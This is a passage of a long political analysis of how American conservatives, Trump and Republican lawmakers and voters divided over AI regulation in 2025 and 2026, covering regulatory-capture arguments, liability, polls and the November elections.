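| Step | Hemingway | Kremer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants a favor | Heads of the top AI companies | Technology billionaires who claim to speak for MAGA |
| What they want | Rules that keep smaller rivals down | Freedom from rules |
| How they get it | They stir up alarm about AI | They spend on elections and court Republicans |
| What they tell the public | AI could be catastrophic | Regulation would help China |
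| Who pays for it | Competitors, and conservatives open to censorship | Workers, children and towns with data centers |

Kremer describes what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", in which an industry uses its influence to weaken regulation that would serve the public. George Stigler's theory covers both versions of capture, because an industry can buy either a protective rule or the removal of a costly one.

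If Hemingway's version is right, the largest companies will support costly rules together, the rules will hurt challengers more than leaders, and fewer new competitors will appear once the rules are in force. If Kremer's is right, large companies will fight rules even when those rules exempt their smaller rivals, and they will spend money against candidates who want safeguards.

California's SB 53 comes close to a direct test of the two accounts, since it exempted small companies from its main requirements. Kremer's account fits the evidence better than Hemingway's, because Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly and most of the industry's early political money went to opposing regulation. But Kremer goes too far in saying that the industry opposes "any guardrails", since Anthropic supported SB 53 and even the super PAC Leading the Future says it wants a federal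 framework.

Some outcomes would fit both accounts, such as a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws. Kremer would say that the companies had bought their freedom from regulation, and Hemingway could say that the leading companies had written the rules for everyone else. Comparing a challenger's costs before and after the law would help show which was right. The law would have benefited the whole industry if costs fell for both the challenger and the leaders, but it would have protected the leaders from competition if their costs fell while the challenger's rose.

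Some conservative commentators' posts also look suspicious. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) found that more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, had posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Johnston's headline raises the possibility that somebody was paying them, but the similarity of the posts isn't enough to tell. Still, the bill was not among the biggest stories of the week, so coincidence is a less likely explanation for these posts than for five Democrats discussing AI in September.

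Kremer and Hemingway both complain that technology companies censored conservatives, but they draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Hemingway fears that it would give the censors more power. Kremer thinks they already have that power and will keep it if nobody regulates them.

However, Kremer is careless when she writes that "the same billionaires" who silenced Trump after the 2020 election now want to lead his movement. That description fits Zuckerberg, and Andreessen sat on Facebook's board when it suspended Trump, but Sacks and Lonsdale ran none of the platforms that banned him.

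### The tech right's case

The tech right expects AI to cure diseases and make the country much richer, and considers delay itself harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* argues that entrepreneurs enlarge the economy for everyone and compares fear of AI to past fear of nuclear power. The comparison has some merit, because coal plants that ran in place of nuclear ones killed far more Americans through air pollution than nuclear accidents did. Hardly anyone blamed the people who had stopped the reactors.

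But nuclear power is an odd model for an industry that wants few rules. The federal government licenses every commercial reactor. In 1957 Congress limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the worst case.

James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer, accused the populists of inconsistency. *Luddite's lament* (Pethokoukis, 2025) contrasts Senator Josh Hawley's September 2025 speech against AI with his 2019 op-ed, which complained that American innovation had become trivial and called for a return to curing diseases and reaching the stars. Hawley could answer that chatbots are not the kind of innovation he wanted, but AI may well help cure diseases.

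The tech right's most urgent argument is that the United States is racing China for a technology that will decide the century, so any constraint on American companies could be fatal. This argument is much stronger against a general slowdown than against the testing that Bannon and Kremer asked for. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If a new law made each model wait one month for a safety test before its release, the public lead would fall to seven months and stay there, because developers could keep working during the test. If a law instead slowed American research by 10 percent, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months every year and disappear in less than seven years, assuming China kept its pace.

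Kremer replies that the same people want to sell China the chips it needs. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, do support the sales, and say that exports keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. But not everyone who favors building fast agrees. The American Conservative notes that the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, both otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the sales.

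The third part of the case is distrust of new agencies. Officials will face hearings if they approve a harmful model, but patients who might have benefited from a delayed model probably won't complain, so officials tend to be too slow even if no company has captured them. This is also why much of the tech right supports preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, since fifty states could set up fifty approval processes. They therefore disagree with conservatives who want states to decide more for themselves.

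Like Erickson and Strom, some opponents of licensing would rely on liability. A licensing agency decides beforehand whether a company may release a model, while a court decides afterwards whether the company must pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well where companies understand their risks better than officials do, but badly where a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. AI companies usually do understand their risks better than officials.

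A hypothetical company illustrates the second problem. It is worth $10 billion and has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The average harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its own average loss is only $10 million a year. It would therefore lose money by paying $50 million a year for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent twice its cost in harm on average.

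Liability thus works well for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, but poorly for the disasters that Amodei and Bannon describe. Because most American liability law is state law, broad federal preemption could also remove the lawsuits that are supposed to make an agency unnecessary.

### Hammer's moral panic

Josh Hammer, a syndicated columnist, used the language of an information operation but accepted some regulation. In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026), published on September 18 and also carried by PJ Media, he wrote that many Americans were "falling for the anti-AI information operation." He called the alarm "digital COVID" and suspected Elon Musk, whom he considers friendly to Trump, of seeking regulatory capture. But he blamed both parties for looking for a scapegoat before the election, and he named no hidden organizer.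 His evidence consists of public statements by executives and politicians.

He also tried to show how fast opinion had turned by comparing two polls on different questions. In December 2025, a Navigator Research poll found Americans about evenly divided between favoring data centers, opposing them and having no clear view. In a September Politico poll, 63 percent thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". Someone could have favored data centers in December while already believing that AI had that potential.

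Hammer mainly argued that politicians owe the public their own judgment during a panic. He quoted Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British statesman, who said that a representative betrays his voters if he gives up his judgment to please them. Hammer therefore thought Trump showed leadership when he called the alarm a "hoax", even though he expected it to cost Republicans votes in November and said Senator Jon Husted of Ohio might lose.

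Burke's principle doesn't help decide whether the danger is real, though. By the same principle, a senator who studied the Hugging Face intrusion and found it alarming would have a duty to support regulation even if voters opposed it. Hammer compares the alarm to the Salem witch trials but doesn't discuss the intrusion or any other evidence about AI's dangers. He concedes that models should not tell a troubled girl how to hurt herself and that some specific rules are "desirable, even necessary", and he calls only a complete halt "suicidal". Apart from his tone, he is close to many Republicans who want modest rules.

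### Fear of any administration

Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer at the Christian conservative Family Research Council, shares the populists' view of the companies. In his Patriot Post essay, he calls their leaders "robber barons" and recalls that social media companies suppressed news stories. But he opposed the May letter because letting the government approve or refuse AI models would give it power over speech and information, which each new administration would inherit.

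His examples are the Internal Revenue Service, which singled out Tea Party groups, and the FBI, which made at least 17 significant errors in its applications to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser. The IRS did single out Tea Party groups, but Maginnis overstates the number. He counts 292 conservative organizations, while the 2013 inspector general's report found that the IRS had set aside 298 groups of all kinds for political review, about a third of them with names such as "Tea Party" or "Patriots". The FBI case supports him better than he explains, because two of the four applications date from Trump's own presidency, when a friendly president did not protect the adviser from the agency.

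Maginnis proposes an alternative set of principles, including transparency, constitutional restraint, parental authority and local influence. Parents can keep a child away from a chatbot, and a county can refuse a data center, but neither can find out whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Maginnis accepts that bioweapons are a genuine concern, but he doesn't say who should test for that risk if neither the companies nor Washington can be trusted to do it.

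The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* takes a similar position but gives more practical advice. It rejects a "safety bureaucracy", policy "written by the loudest incumbent firms", and the hope that markets will settle everything. It argues that accountable officials should make decisions about liberty and livelihood, auditors should be able to check the AI that agencies use, and residents should have a say over projects such as Stratos, a development of about 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah. Maginnis could support nearly all of these proposals, because most of them limit the government's own use of AI. For the same reason, they would do little to stop a company's model from breaking into another company's computers.

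### Three groups, or four

The same magazine had drawn a map of the whole dispute on August 22, in the article on how AI is splitting the right. Its author, the senior editor Luke Nicastro, described three groups:

- Skeptics are mostly religious and populist conservatives who see more danger than opportunity in fast AI development. Nicastro includes Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah, Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox.
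- Techno-optimists want to build as quickly as possible. They are the smallest group but have the most money and the best access to the White House. Sacks and Andreessen belong here, as does Dean Ball, who left the Trump administration and now works for OpenAI.
- The pro-business middle includes most elected Republicans. They dislike regulation and usually side with the optimists, but will make cheap concessions, such as asking data centers to pay for their own power.

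Nicastro expected the optimists to keep their advantage because they had money and momentum, while the skeptics lacked a clear positive vision. He thought lasting hostility from voters could still sway those in the middle.

In January, White House correspondent Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell had told Bannon that she saw four coalitions competing for Trump's attention, three of them united against the tech accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Her count differs from Nicastro's but is compatible with it, because she was counting factions that lobby the president, while Nicastro was also counting legislators, most of whom have no strong opinion.

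Hemingway and Maginnis don't obviously fit either classification, because they distrust the companies as much as the skeptics do and regulators as much as the optimists do. Nicastro allows for such cases by describing his groups as tendencies. In an episode of The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* (2026) recorded on September 15, he and two colleagues discussed whether regulation might be worse than the risk from AI.

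### The beliefs behind the positions

Four beliefs account for most of these differences.

| Who | AI companies | Federal regulators | China | Danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannon, Kremer | Untrustworthy | Useful if they act now | Often an excuse for the companies | Possibly catastrophic |
| Tech right | Good for the country | Slow and harmful | The main threat | Exaggerated or manageable |
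| Hemingway | Seeking control | Dangerous after Trump | Not central to her argument | A legitimate concern |
| Hammer | Feeding a panic | Useful for some specific rules | Absent from his column | Real harms, but no apocalypse |
| Maginnis | Untrustworthy | Dangerous under anyone | A rival, and a warning about state power | Serious |

Some form of distrust of the companies appears in four of the five rows, so it doesn't determine whether a conservative supports regulation. Bannon and Maginnis disagree most sharply. They agree about the companies and largely about the danger, but differ about the government.

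An example with invented numbers shows how that one difference can be enough to put two conservatives on opposite sides. Both think AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, which they score as a loss of 1,000, and that government testing would halve that chance. Testing would therefore cut the expected loss from 20 to 10. Both also think that officials who abused the power to approve models would do harm they score as 20. The first puts the chance of abuse at 20 percent, which makes the expected harm 4, and supports testing because its benefit of 10 is larger. The second puts the chance at 80 percent, which makes the expected harm 16, and opposes testing.

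If both came to believe that the chance of disaster was 4 percent, testing would be worth 20, and the second would support it too without trusting Washington any more than before. An event like the Hugging Face intrusion can therefore win over people like Maginnis, but it will have less effect on someone who believes the companies staged it.

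## How Trump, Republican officials and Republican voters divided

For more than a year before the September alarm, Republicans had been arguing about who should regulate AI. On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill, 215 to 214. The bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for it, said within two weeks that she hadn't known about that provision and would have voted no if she had.

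In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with him on a five-year version, but abandoned it a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Tillis told The Dispatch that a patchwork of state rules would be a huge mistake, because China was not regulating AI "on a province level."

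The senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted against it once it was sure to lose and told reporters it would "absolutely" come back.

Trump and his allies in Congress renewed the push for a moratorium in November, as Common Dreams reported. They hoped to put it in the annual defense bill. Republicans were too divided for that, according to Everett (2025) in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*. Josh Hawley of Missouri told him, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though."

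### The December order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a single national standard and directed officials to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and through federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

By the next afternoon, no Republican in Congress who had been cautious about AI had condemned the order, according to Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025). The only one who commented agreed with Trump that the country needed federal standards.

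Republicans in the states objected more openly. In March 2026, more than 50 Republican lawmakers from 22 states wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the White House's efforts, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The White House's AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026). The true number of objectors was probably higher, since Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that month that Republican legislators in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House.

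Later that month the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national law. The framework did not settle the party's disputes about protecting children and overriding the states, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). Marsha Blackburn then drafted a bill based on it, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In an April statement from her Senate office, *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), she called for "one rulebook" that would protect children and creators and prevent censorship. This was largely consistent with her position in 2025, when she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed any federal protections.

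Trump did not consistently favor leaving the companies alone, either. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described how his administration, which said it opposed regulation, systematically intervened in particular companies without clear rules. Trump also wanted the government to take shares in the largest AI companies. At least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed the idea, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Cruz and Hawley, who disagree about most AI policy, both opposed it.

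### Trump's posts of September 14

On Monday, September 14, the day after his remarks in Ireland, Trump posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX". He also wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that the one guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

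That afternoon Trump called AI's critics "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said people would soon find out that they worked for someone who did not have America's interests in mind. He compared the fear of AI to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and attributed all of these to "Radical Left Dumocrats", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He offered no evidence for these claims.

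Trump also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. That fits badly with the rest of what he said, because if powerful models pose no serious danger, it's hard to see why the government had to restrict one of Anthropic's.

### Did Trump and the commentators influence each other?

Trump and the conservative writers agreed that the alarm was not what it seemed, but they disagreed about important parts of the explanation.

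| Subject | Conservative writers | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| The danger itself | Hemingway and Lyman accepted that there were good reasons to worry, and Strom left the question open | A "HOAX" |
| What regulation would do to AI companies | Protect the leaders from competitors, according to Hemingway and Strom | Bankrupt them if the rules were strong |
| Democrats | Allied with the executives, or spreading panic before the midterms | Responsible for this hoax and earlier ones |
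| China | The source of disinformation about data centers, according to PJ Media and Townhall | The only party happy about the backlash |

The disagreement about the companies suggests that Trump had not simply adopted Hemingway's argument, though the order of events means he could have been influenced. Hemingway spoke on Fox on Sunday morning, and Miranda Devine's New York Post column, which brought up climate politics, came out the same day. Trump made his own comparison with climate change on Monday afternoon. But he has called global warming a hoax for more than a decade, so he could have made the comparison without prompting. No public evidence shows that he had seen Hemingway's interview or Devine's column.

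Trump's contacts with technology executives are better documented. The Associated Press reported that he called Jensen Huang of Nvidia that Monday, while Huang was recording a podcast, and that the two agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Trump had met Sam Altman the week before, at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. Altman favored a slowdown, so the two executives could not both have persuaded him.

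There is plenty of evidence that Trump influenced the commentators. RedState published *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (Weiss, 2026) at 11:08 that Monday morning. The next evening Legal Insurrection ran *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026), which quoted several of the posts and used the phrase "the climate change hoax" in its own text. The Patriot Post made the comparison two days later and credited Trump. But he didn't start the argument, because Strom's first article and Hemingway's interview came before the posts.

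### From "hoax" to guardrails

Over the next two months Trump spoke about the danger differently. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

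These statements can be reconciled because a president can set up a task force, ask companies to hire auditors and restrict a particular model without a new law. Trump had already signed an order asking the leading companies to let the government review new models 30 days before release. American Compass, a conservative think tank, noted that this was voluntary. Trump could call these measures guardrails and still oppose a statute that binds the companies and limits his discretion. His September post about a strong president expressed the same preference for presidential discretion more crudely.

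His view of the danger changed, however. In September he dismissed "all other things bad" about AI along with the end of the world. By November he was telling other governments that some of those things needed managing. He doesn't seem to have explained the change, which may reflect his advisers, the polls, or something he learned in office. Commentators who had cited him in September as proof that the alarm was empty could not rely on him in the same way by November.

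### Speaker Johnson and the calendar

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, changed his emphasis within two days. On the evening of September 13, before Trump's posts, he wrote that "We all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails" and that Congress should design them carefully, to preserve American innovation and the lead over China. Boudreaux reported that on Monday Johnson warned reporters about lawmakers' reflex for "red tape".

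By Tuesday he sounded more like Hemingway. "We're 49 days out from an election," he said. "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up." He did not say who had created it. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) quotes these remarks and his defense of Trump, that the president had only denied that everyone would be dead in ten years. Trump had denied much more than that. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance also backed the president.

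Johnson's control of the House's schedule mattered more than his choice of words. The House was due to leave that week and return in early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that a group of Democrats asked him to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. He sent members home anyway, after they passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs that did not address the danger Coxon and Amodei had described.

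The recess ensured that the House would not vote on any AI safeguards before the election. By itself, it doesn't show that Johnson thought the alarm was fake, because six weeks is very little time to write a good law on frontier AI and members of both parties wanted to campaign.

### Republicans who took the danger seriously

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, and most did not accept Trump's position as the party's. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called it "the least popular position in America". John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", meaning AI systems that no longer work for people. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier".

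The dozen or so Republicans who contradicted Trump on the record were about one in twenty of the roughly 270 in Congress. The real share who disagreed with him was probably higher, since reporters did not question every member and some who disagreed may have kept quiet. Raw Story's summary of the MS NOW report calls the disagreement "rare and wide-ranging", and Republicans seldom contradict Trump publicly in such numbers less than two months before an election. Tillis was retiring and had little to lose. Cramer and Kennedy were not on the ballot in 2026, but Van Drew was.

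Tillis gave the firmest answer. "It's not a hoax," he said, and he suggested that whoever was telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic had seen. He was the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium on state laws. A Republican can therefore believe the danger is real and still want to stop states from regulating AI, if he expects Washington to regulate it instead.

Other Republicans doubted the companies' motives. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee that handles most AI bills, said their requests looked like "rent-seeking", an economist's term for using government to gain income that a business couldn't earn in competition. Rick Scott of Florida said that when companies asked him to regulate them while he was governor, they meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products that they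 would later sell. All three spoke to Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

Scott and Budd made Hemingway's argument about regulatory capture but left out the Democrats. Scott's experience as governor gave him a fair reason to be suspicious. He also asked why anyone with a family would build something that might kill their family, which is close to Hemingway's remark that Amodei could simply stop. Budd was suspicious too, but he was still concerned about the danger and wanted the companies to concentrate their engineers on safety.

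The table sets what several Republicans said beside what they did, because the two did not always match.

| Republican | Position in the debate | Votes, bills and other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | Careful guardrails, with doubts about the timing of the alarm | Let the House leave until after the election |
| Ted Cruz | Large companies want protection from competitors | Led the effort to block state AI laws, and proposed letting AI companies test products under relaxed federal rules |
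| Tim Sheehy | Some guardrails, but no slowdown | Argued for one federal framework and against fifty state ones |
| Thom Tillis | The danger is real | Cast the only vote to keep the 2025 moratorium |
| Marsha Blackburn | Protect children and creators | Led the 2025 vote against the moratorium, then drafted a national law |
| Josh Hawley | AI threatens children, workers and national security | Introduced two bills with a Democrat |
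| Celeste Maloy | Congress needs emergency powers and outside tests | Helped release the outline of the SAFE AI Act |

Sheehy, a senator from Montana, took a position close to what Johnson wrote before Trump's posts. "We don't wanna slow it down," he said in Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026), though he also wanted development to be safe. Few Republicans would disagree with that, but they would disagree about what to do if a safety test took three months and a Chinese competitor released its model in two.

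### Hawley, Maloy and Roy

Hawley had introduced his bills with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal before the alarm. The GUARD Act would restrict minors' use of AI companion chatbots. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part. Hawley told Raw Story for *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that the bill was "pretty modest". Its demands are modest, since developers would mainly have to supply information and submit to tests, but unlike a voluntary review, they would be mandatory.

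Hawley's objections go beyond catastrophe. In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), he complained about electricity bills and chatbots that challenged people's religious beliefs. In his opinion article *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, he wrote that the final stake was "not job loss" but whether a few people would rule the rest. He said he had talked to Trump about children's safety and electricity costs, and he praised the president's position on electricity costs. Hawley has thus opposed much of Trump's AI policy without opposing Trump himself.

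Maloy, a representative from Utah, is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, whose outline she released with two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Her support makes the draft nominally bipartisan, but one Republican is little support for passing a bill that Trump could veto. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have put lighter duties on the companies.

Boudreaux names Hawley and Representative Chip Roy of Texas among the few Republicans who had urged caution about AI's rapid advance, and judges that most of the party worried more about overregulation. Roy and Tillis both leave Congress in January 2027.

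### What Republican voters thought

Before the alarm, Republican voters supported AI rules much more than Trump's posts would suggest. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. They asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose the rules, compared with 88 percent of Democrats.

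Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI in a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults. Fifty percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, counting people who leaned toward each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

By March 2026, Vanderbilt University's pollsters had found that more Republicans than Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). That fits with another Pew survey from 2025, in which 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans may have been picturing rules that Trump's officials would write. Hemingway warned about the officials who would come after them, and Republican support for regulation could fall if a Democrat won in 2028.

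General support for AI rules is also weak evidence of support for a particular law. Someone who favors "rules for AI safety" might want a ban on sexual chatbots for children, a test for biological weapons, or a requirement that data centers pay for their own power. Hawley and Blackburn could both cite these polls to support their very different bills.

The polls from the fall of 2026 are about the pace of AI development and the dangers of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago.

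National totals can hide a large gap between the parties. In the September Politico poll that Josh Hammer cited, 63 percent said AI could destroy humanity. If Republicans were 30 percent of respondents and 75 percent of everyone else agreed, the total would reach 63 percent with only 35 percent of Republicans agreeing. If 60 percent of everyone else agreed, it would take 70 percent of Republicans. The result therefore fits a Republican electorate that mostly sided with Trump about as well as one that mostly rejected his view.

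No pollster appears to have asked Republicans whether the warnings were a hoax or an organized operation. Polls about AI's danger don't answer this, because a voter can think, as Hemingway does, that AI is dangerous and that somebody is exploiting the fear. To find out, pollsters would need to ask separately about the danger and about the motives of the people warning of it. They would also need to ask the same people before and after September 14, since many voters adopt their party leader's opinion on a subject they haven't thought much about.

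The closest substitute is the judgment of Republican politicians, who have a professional interest in knowing what their voters think. Cramer thought hardly anyone agreed with Trump. Hammer did agree with him, but expected the party to lose votes over the position. Both could be wrong about Republicans in particular, because a candidate in a close race also has to worry about independents.

### AI and the results of November 3

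Republicans had been worrying about losing votes over AI for almost a year. In December 2025, after Trump's order against state AI laws, Brad Littlejohn, then a policy adviser at American Compass, told NOTUS that Democrats were "going to score some wins off of AI backlash".

Democrats won important races in November. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him over data centers. Hammer had thought Husted might lose. Democrats kept campaigning against the technology industry after the election.

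This shows only that politicians and campaigners thought the issue worked. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm election since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002, so Democrats could expect gains without the AI issue. Voters were also unhappy about prices, and the war with Iran was in the news. Brown had the advantage of having already represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years.

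The ballot measures don't settle the matter either, because a resident of Piqua could vote both to ban data centers and for Husted, and in such a Republican county many people probably did. Since candidates of both parties campaigned on data centers, the issue could also have moved many votes in both directions without changing the totals much.

Ohio would be a good place to look for an effect, because some of its towns voted on data centers and most did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brown did eight points better than a typical Democrat in the towns with a measure and six points better elsewhere. The fight over data centers might explain the extra two points. But if those towns cast 3 percent of the state's votes, that difference would have added only 0.06 points to his statewide result.

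That comparison would miss the effect of television ads, which reached both kinds of towns. Researchers could measure that effect by having a campaign show its AI ads to randomly selected voters, then surveying those voters and others who hadn't seen the ads. But the survey would only measure changes in what people told a pollster, and ads often change those answers more than they change votes. As of early December, nobody appears to have published either kind of study. Husted's defeat therefore confirms Hammer's forecast about one race, but not his explanation of why Husted would lose.
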